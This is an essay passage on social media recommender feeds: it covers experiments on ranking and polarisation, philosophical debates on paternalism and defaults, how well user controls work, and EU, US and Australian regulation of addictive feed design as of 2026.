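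In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test and did ask people about their experience. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on the desktop versions of Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 election. One alternative, Diverse Approval, replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would value. Another moved thoughtful or compassionate posts up and insults and outrage down. A third added news from 95 outlets of varied politics. A fourth promoted constructive posts without demoting hostile ones, and the fifth showed political posts that defied party stereotypes.

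Together, the five feeds reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, which is a small effect. Hostility was one of ten main outcomes, only three of which changed significantly. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, 0.2 fewer on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform made the change for everyone, because in the experiment they couldn't alter phone feeds and creators had no reason to adapt.

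Users were slightly less satisfied. Their scores on an index of recent experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations, and their well-being did not detectably change. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's post about the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that the team hadn't tested the feeds enough with users, or that news about the other side is "just kind of a downer".

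The average combines feeds that affected users differently. Adding news reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations and worsened users' experience by 0.068. Promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones reduced hostility by almost as much, 0.042, with no significant loss of satisfaction. An operator could adopt this second feed for the sake of its users or of other people, but it could justify adding news only by giving some weight to people other than the user, such as neighbours she might otherwise have grown hostile to.

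Diverse Approval, the feed closest to ranking by agreement, did not significantly reduce hostility on its own. This is only weak evidence against ranking by agreement, because the estimated effect was still a reduction and the feed used a language model's predictions of each party's approval instead of approval data collected from people.

*'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (Northwestern University, 2026) describes an experiment in which William Brady and co-authors built three feeds for 2,000 Bluesky users. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest first, and one gave less room to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. After the 2024 election, the engagement feed contained nearly 80 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one. In that period, users of the third feed enjoyed Bluesky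 more than users of the engagement feed did. Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not carry over to a more divided audience, and the prolific posters who lost reach may have enjoyed the change less.

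## Paternalism, user control and the law

An operator that holds back the clip of Daniel restricts its users for his sake. If it stops showing Maya clips at midnight because she will be tired, it restricts her for her own sake, and she could fairly ask what gives it the right. Her wish for one more clip may be a poor guide to her welfare, but that alone doesn't entitle a company or a government to refuse it.

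### Ends and means

Philosophers call this kind of interference paternalism. On a standard definition by Gerald Dworkin, a person acts paternalistically if he interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, because he thinks it will make her better off. An operator that shuts its app at midnight to save on computing costs isn't being paternalistic, because it isn't doing it for Maya's good. A friend who hides her phone at her request isn't being paternalistic either, because she consented.

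Paternalists may interfere with a person's means or with her ends, a difference Gerald Dworkin illustrates with seat belts. A driver may care far more about safety than comfort and still not buckle up, so a law that makes him do so serves his own end. If another driver prefers the feeling of freedom to the extra safety, the same law overrides what he wants. A midnight cut-off would help Maya if she wants to be rested, but her neighbour, who can sleep in, would lose an hour's viewing and gain no benefit.

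John Stuart Mill, who opposed paternalism towards adults, allowed one exception in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. On this view, an app may tell Maya that it is one in the morning and that she has been watching for two hours, but it should let her continue if she still wants to.

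### The unavoidable default

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue that some steering of people's choices is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some dish first, and people are more likely to take it. An employer has to decide what happens to new staff who never fill in the pension form. They had earlier described an American company where initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent once employees were enrolled by default. Since the designer will influence people whatever she does, they say, she should choose the arrangement that makes people better off "as judged by themselves" and let anyone who disagrees opt out easily. They call this libertarian paternalism.

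Every feed has defaults too. When a clip ends, the next one either starts automatically or waits for Maya to play it. When she opens the app, she sees either recommendations or posts from accounts she follows. Sunstein's test for manipulation is whether an influence bypasses a person's capacity for reflective choice, and a default that Maya can see and easily change need not do that.

The argument shows that an operator does not become neutral by leaving things as they are. But an operator that cannot avoid affecting people is still responsible for how it affects them, just as the man on the crowded train is. It must answer for choosing autoplay instead of a pause, for example. An operator can also ask people what they want before it shows them anything, but it must still decide what to do when someone closes the question without answering.

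Robert Sugden, a critic of the idea of an inner rational agent, asks whether Maya's judgement at breakfast or her judgement at midnight should count. Sunstein replied in 2018 by distinguishing three kinds of case. In the first, people already know what they want and a default helps them get it, as when a football fan opens an app to find Saturday's fixtures. In the second, people acknowledge a self-control problem and a default helps them overcome it. In the third, people would be content with whichever outcome the default produced. Sunstein accepts that the standard may not determine which outcome is better in the third kind of case, which includes a feed that can teach Maya to love either opera or jazz.

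Sugden's own proposal, in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), is that economists stop asking what would make people better off. He thinks they too often address their advice to an imaginary benevolent ruler, when they should ask what individuals could agree to among themselves. He argues that each person has reason to want more opportunity to get whatever she turns out to want, even if her wants are inconsistent. On this view, a shopkeeper who stocks both cake and fruit serves her customers well, and it isn't her business to decide which they ought to prefer.

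The two standards conflict in Anwar and colleagues' example, where adding a tempting clip to the menu led Maya to skip a more enriching comedy. Under the standard of *Nudge*, the operator should probably leave the clip out or make it less prominent. Under Sugden's standard, the longer menu gives her more opportunity, and how she uses it is up to her.

Sugden's view suits a shop better than a feed, because a shopper can look along the shelves but nobody can look through billions of posts. Any operator that shows Maya ten of them has already done most of the choosing. The opportunity standard can require that she be able to search, leave, switch to another ranking and understand what she is switching to. Sugden and Alexia Gaudeul have written about firms that make their offers needlessly hard to compare. An operator that hides its chronological feed four menus deep reduces people's opportunities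 in much the same way, and someone who rejects every nudge can still object to that.

### Maya, a child and a request made in advance

If Maya has asked for nothing, the best case for interfering is that a small default can help her without inconveniencing her neighbour much. Suppose autoplay turns off at midnight and anyone can turn it back on with one tap. This delays her neighbour by a second or two and gives Maya a moment to notice the time before deciding whether to continue. An operator that locked everyone out until morning would have to claim that sleep matters more than whatever else a person is doing at that hour, and it can't know that about people it has never asked.

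Mill's principle does not cover children, because he meant it only for people "in the maturity of their faculties". A nine-year-old may not understand how losing a night's sleep will affect him, and he has few settled goals for anyone to override. Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should protect the choices children will be able to make for themselves when they are older. A feed that gave a nine-year-old a strong taste for one kind of clip before he had tried much else could narrow that future, even if he enjoyed watching.

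That doesn't mean the operator should decide, since it profits from the child's attention and knows much less about him than his parents do. But parents can't watch every session, and the tools companies give them take time and some technical skill to set up. This is a good reason for governments to set minimum standards for children that they wouldn't impose on adults.

If a user asked in advance to be stopped, and her consent still holds, an operator that enforces her limit isn't acting paternalistically in Gerald Dworkin's sense. Whether earlier consent still holds is a hard question outside media as well. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed a woman who asks her obstetrician, before labour, to withhold anaesthetic even if she later begs for it. If she begs, he has to disregard one of her requests. Schelling thought there was no general rule that the earlier request should take priority,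 and doctors may reasonably doubt that she knew what the pain would be like when she made it.

Stopping a video is far less serious, and Maya has been through many such evenings, so she knows what she is asking for. Her request should carry more weight if it specifies a time, expires unless she renews it and allows for exceptions like the nurse's double shift. A lock that nobody can override would be hard to justify in an app that people also use to reach their families.

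An advance request is hard to judge by Sugden's standard, because a lock gives Maya an opportunity at breakfast by taking one away at midnight. But an operator that refuses to offer locks denies her something she wants and would probably pay for, judging by the volunteers in Allcott and colleagues' experiment.

### What the controls change

User control seems to avoid the dispute, since an operator that follows Maya's instructions doesn't have to judge what is good for her. How well this works depends on whether people use the controls and whether the controls have any effect.

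The best evidence is on chronological feeds. For three months around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not change significantly. A chronological feed therefore makes it easier for a platform to lose users, but it isn't simply a healthier version of the ranked feed. The participants didn't ask for the change, so the experiment can't show how many would keep it.

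YouTube's buttons for rejecting recommendations fail to prevent most unwanted ones. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla studied the recommendations of 22,722 volunteers and compared people who used the buttons with people who didn't. Pressing "not interested" prevented about 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations, "dislike" 12 per cent, and removing a video from the viewing history 29 per cent. "Don't recommend channel" was the most effective, at 43 per cent.

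The effects of time limits vary a great deal with their design. TikTok automatically gives users aged 13 to 17 a one-hour daily limit, but they can dismiss the warning. According to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024, the tool cut teenagers' use by 1.4 per cent in a company test, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment cut use by 16 per cent. Those participants were adult volunteers, which may explain part of the gap, but they also chose their own limits, and some couldn't cancel them at once, whereas TikTok's notice appears by default.

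A newer kind of control lets people instruct a recommender in ordinary words, as OpenAI's Sora did at launch. Maya could write "comedy is fine, but nothing after eleven that makes me want to stay up", which no combination of likes and skips would convey. She could also give a reason, and a system that could interpret it could apply it to clips she had never seen. The operator still has to decide how far her instruction should outweigh predicted engagement, so she needs to be able to check that the recommender did what she asked.

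Control could also pass to someone other than the operator. Under third-party ranking, people keep the same friends and posts but choose an outside body, such as a newspaper or a university, to rank the posts. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, describes decentralised networks as a "live experiment" in separating the network from the ranking, and says reform should not end with a switch for turning off personalisation. An outside body that earns nothing from Maya's late nights has less reason to prolong them. It could still mistake long sessions for success if it learned only from her behaviour. It would also need access to her data, and perhaps to her friends' posts.

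All of these controls require the user to act. Rashina Hoda, a software engineering professor at Monash University, said in The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that she worried about how many people would use an opt-out, because social media encourages inertia. The Knight-Georgetown Institute similarly observes that only a fraction of users change their settings. Low use doesn't show whether people are content, don't know the settings exist, or gave up after a first attempt did nothing.

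### Training a feed by ignoring it

Someone who never opens the settings can still try to train a feed by skipping what she doesn't want to be shown. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses whether this can work for people like Maya. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user has a reflective side and an impulsive one. Here the reflective side decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive side determines how long she then stays. The algorithm optimises for engagement and adapts to what she does. If her reflective side commits to ignoring tempting but worthless items, the algorithm gets more engagement by offering her something else.

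The paper finds that only users who plan far enough ahead can get the algorithm to serve their interests. Users whose planning falls short of a critical horizon end up serving the algorithm's objective instead.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this horizon exists. Suppose Maya has to skip every tempting clip for five days before her feed improves, and she loses 10 units of enjoyment on each of those days. After that, the better feed gives her 4 more units a day than the old one did.

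| Days she looks ahead | Cost of training | Later benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | 8 | −42 |
| 17 | 50 | 48 | −2 |
| 18 | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| 30 | 50 | 100 | +50 |

If she considers only the next week, training the feed doesn't seem worth the effort, so she keeps watching what it shows her. Training seems worthwhile only if she looks at least 18 days ahead. If the app had a button that taught it the same thing in one day, what she gives up would fall to 10, and she would need to look only four days ahead. The paper similarly finds that even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, can considerably reduce how far ahead users need to look.

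This finding seriously weakens the case for leaving users to train their own feeds. People who struggle to think past the next clip most need a better feed, but they are the least likely to persist long enough to get one. The finding comes from a model, and real feeds may learn faster or slower than the algorithm in it. Still, it is a reason to prefer explicit controls to training by behaviour, although Mozilla's figures suggest that some existing buttons don't save users much work.

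### What the law protects

Legislators and courts have set different limits on automated media systems, depending on whether they aimed to protect people's choices, their welfare or their freedom from manipulation.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative interfaces | In force | Freedom from manipulation |
| EU right to a feed without profiling | In force for the largest platforms | Choice |
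| EU findings on TikTok's design | Preliminary | Welfare |
| Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube | Jury verdict of March 2026 | Welfare, especially children's |
| Australian choice of default feed | Law passed, detailed rules pending | Choice |
| Australian design duties towards under-18s | Law passed, not yet in effect | Welfare |

The EU's main law on platforms is the Digital Services Act of 2022. Article 25 forbids platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions". Its examples include giving one option more prominence, repeatedly asking about a choice the user has already made, and making it harder to leave a service than to join. The article doesn't require proof that anyone was left worse off, so Maya could have a complaint even about an evening she enjoyed.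 But because the article concerns interfaces, it is less clear whether it covers the choice of which clips to show her when she is lonely.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering that case. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Loneliness isn't listed, and a single late night would hardly count as significant harm. The Act therefore combines a test for manipulation with a test for welfare, and Maya's feed might escape the ban on either ground.

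Article 38 of the Digital Services Act protects choice more directly. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, which roughly means using personal data to predict someone's interests. That version need not be chronological, since a list of the most popular videos would also qualify. Analysts told The Straits Times that platforms had got round the rule, for example by making the option hard to find. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to remember when users had chosen such a feed instead of returning them to the profiled one. Meta appealed.

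In its case against TikTok, the European Commission has gone beyond user choice and sought changes to the app's design. On 6 February 2026 it issued preliminary findings that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised feed break the Digital Services Act because TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of compulsive use. It said that TikTok had ignored signs such as how long minors use the app at night. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* quotes its view that TikTok "needs to change the basic design of its service", for example by disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective screen-time breaks. According to Nairametrics' *EU rules TikTok's addictive design breaches law, risks 6% global turnover fine* (2026), the Commission considered the existing limits too easy to dismiss.

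The findings are preliminary. TikTok may examine the file and reply, and only a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Help Net Security's *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm* (2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and argued that no single approach to screen time suits everyone.

According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the European Commission added preliminary findings about minors in July. In November it turned to what the feed shows, objecting in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that the more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. Isola explains that the legal basis is the duty to assess and reduce risks under Articles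 34 and 35.

These cases protect the welfare even of users who never asked for protection. Gerald Dworkin calls a measure impure paternalism if it restricts one group to protect another, as a ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers for the good of smokers. An order to disable infinite scroll would bind TikTok, but Maya's neighbour would notice the change too. How much the neighbour could fairly object would depend on the remedy. In *Europe is coming after infinite scroll*, Jacobs quotes Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, who expects anything from a changed default to an outright ban on a feature. A changed default would satisfy Thaler and Sunstein, but a ban would need evidence that the feature harms many people and benefits few.

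American courts have faced similar questions in negligence cases. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman known in court as K.G.M. She had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood and said that their design had damaged her mental health. The jury also found that the companies had failed to warn of the dangers, and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Federal law largely shields platforms from liability for what users post, so her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay rather than particular videos. Both companies disputed the verdict.

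The verdict protects welfare by making companies pay for harm after it occurs, and it concerns a user who was a child when the harm began. The claim about warnings is more about choice, since an informed user (or her parents) might have decided differently. A jury's decision about one person doesn't bind other courts, nor did it establish that feeds like these harm most of their users. It may still affect design, because thousands of similar claims are pending. ACS's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* reports that Meta has since agreed to pay US$18 billion to settle claims by several states that it targeted young users with features meant to keep them engaged.

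### Australia asks the user

Australia's Parliament took a different approach when it passed the Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November 2026. The law's best-known part requires platforms to send new and existing users a message asking whether their default feed should include personalised recommendations or show only the people they follow. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026) described this scheme in September. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, took a view close to Sugden's when he said that if people wanted to doomscroll, "that's up to them".

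The emphasis on defaults is sensible, because many apps already have a tab for followed accounts but open on recommendations every time. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) suggests testing whether a choice made on Friday still counts when the user opens the app on Saturday. But the scheme lets the operator decide how to order the posts, and it would not stop a feed of followed accounts from being endless, so Maya could choose that feed and still be watching at one in the morning.

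The scheme also needs a rule for people who ignore the message. Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* reports that the Greens and some campaigners wanted platforms to get explicit consent before showing anyone algorithmic content. Suppose that out of 100 users, 25 ask for recommendations, 15 ask for followed accounts and 60 close the message without reading it. If recommendations continue unless people refuse them, 85 will have a personalised feed. If platforms need consent first, only 25 will. Under either rule, everyone who made a choice gets what they asked for, but the government's choice of rule determines what the other 60 see.

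Australians do not have the new choice yet, because the law takes effect 12 months after its passage. The details depend on rules that the government is still consulting on. Once the law is in effect, a company that breaches the duty could face a penalty of up to A$109.2 million or 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* reports that individuals will also be able to sue. The opposition voted against the law, and its leader, Angus Taylor, called it an attack on free speech. That objection is mainly to the duty to prevent harm, which could lead cautious companies to remove lawful posts. It is a weak argument against letting people choose a feed.

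For younger people, the same law protects welfare. Services must shield under-18s from design features with "negative behavioural impacts", including addictive ones, while people over 16 get the choice of feed. A 17-year-old therefore gets both, and the law treats her as able to choose her feed but not yet able to handle every design feature in it. Children under 16 can't have accounts on the restricted platforms. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Updates to social media minimum age rules* now defines those platforms partly by design features such as recommender systems tied to an account, endless feeds and displays of likes.

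Harm to people other than the user gets less attention. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) noted that the September draft defined a safe online environment in terms of harmful content and conduct, so it would probably not cover risks to elections or media freedom, which the EU's law does cover.

The draft could eventually help a user who wants to be stopped from using a service. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) would let the minister require "user empowerment tools", which it defines as tools for managing how a service's design features work for the person using them. That definition seems broad enough to cover a lock that Maya sets at breakfast and can't dismiss with one tap at midnight, although the government has so far promised only the choice of feed.
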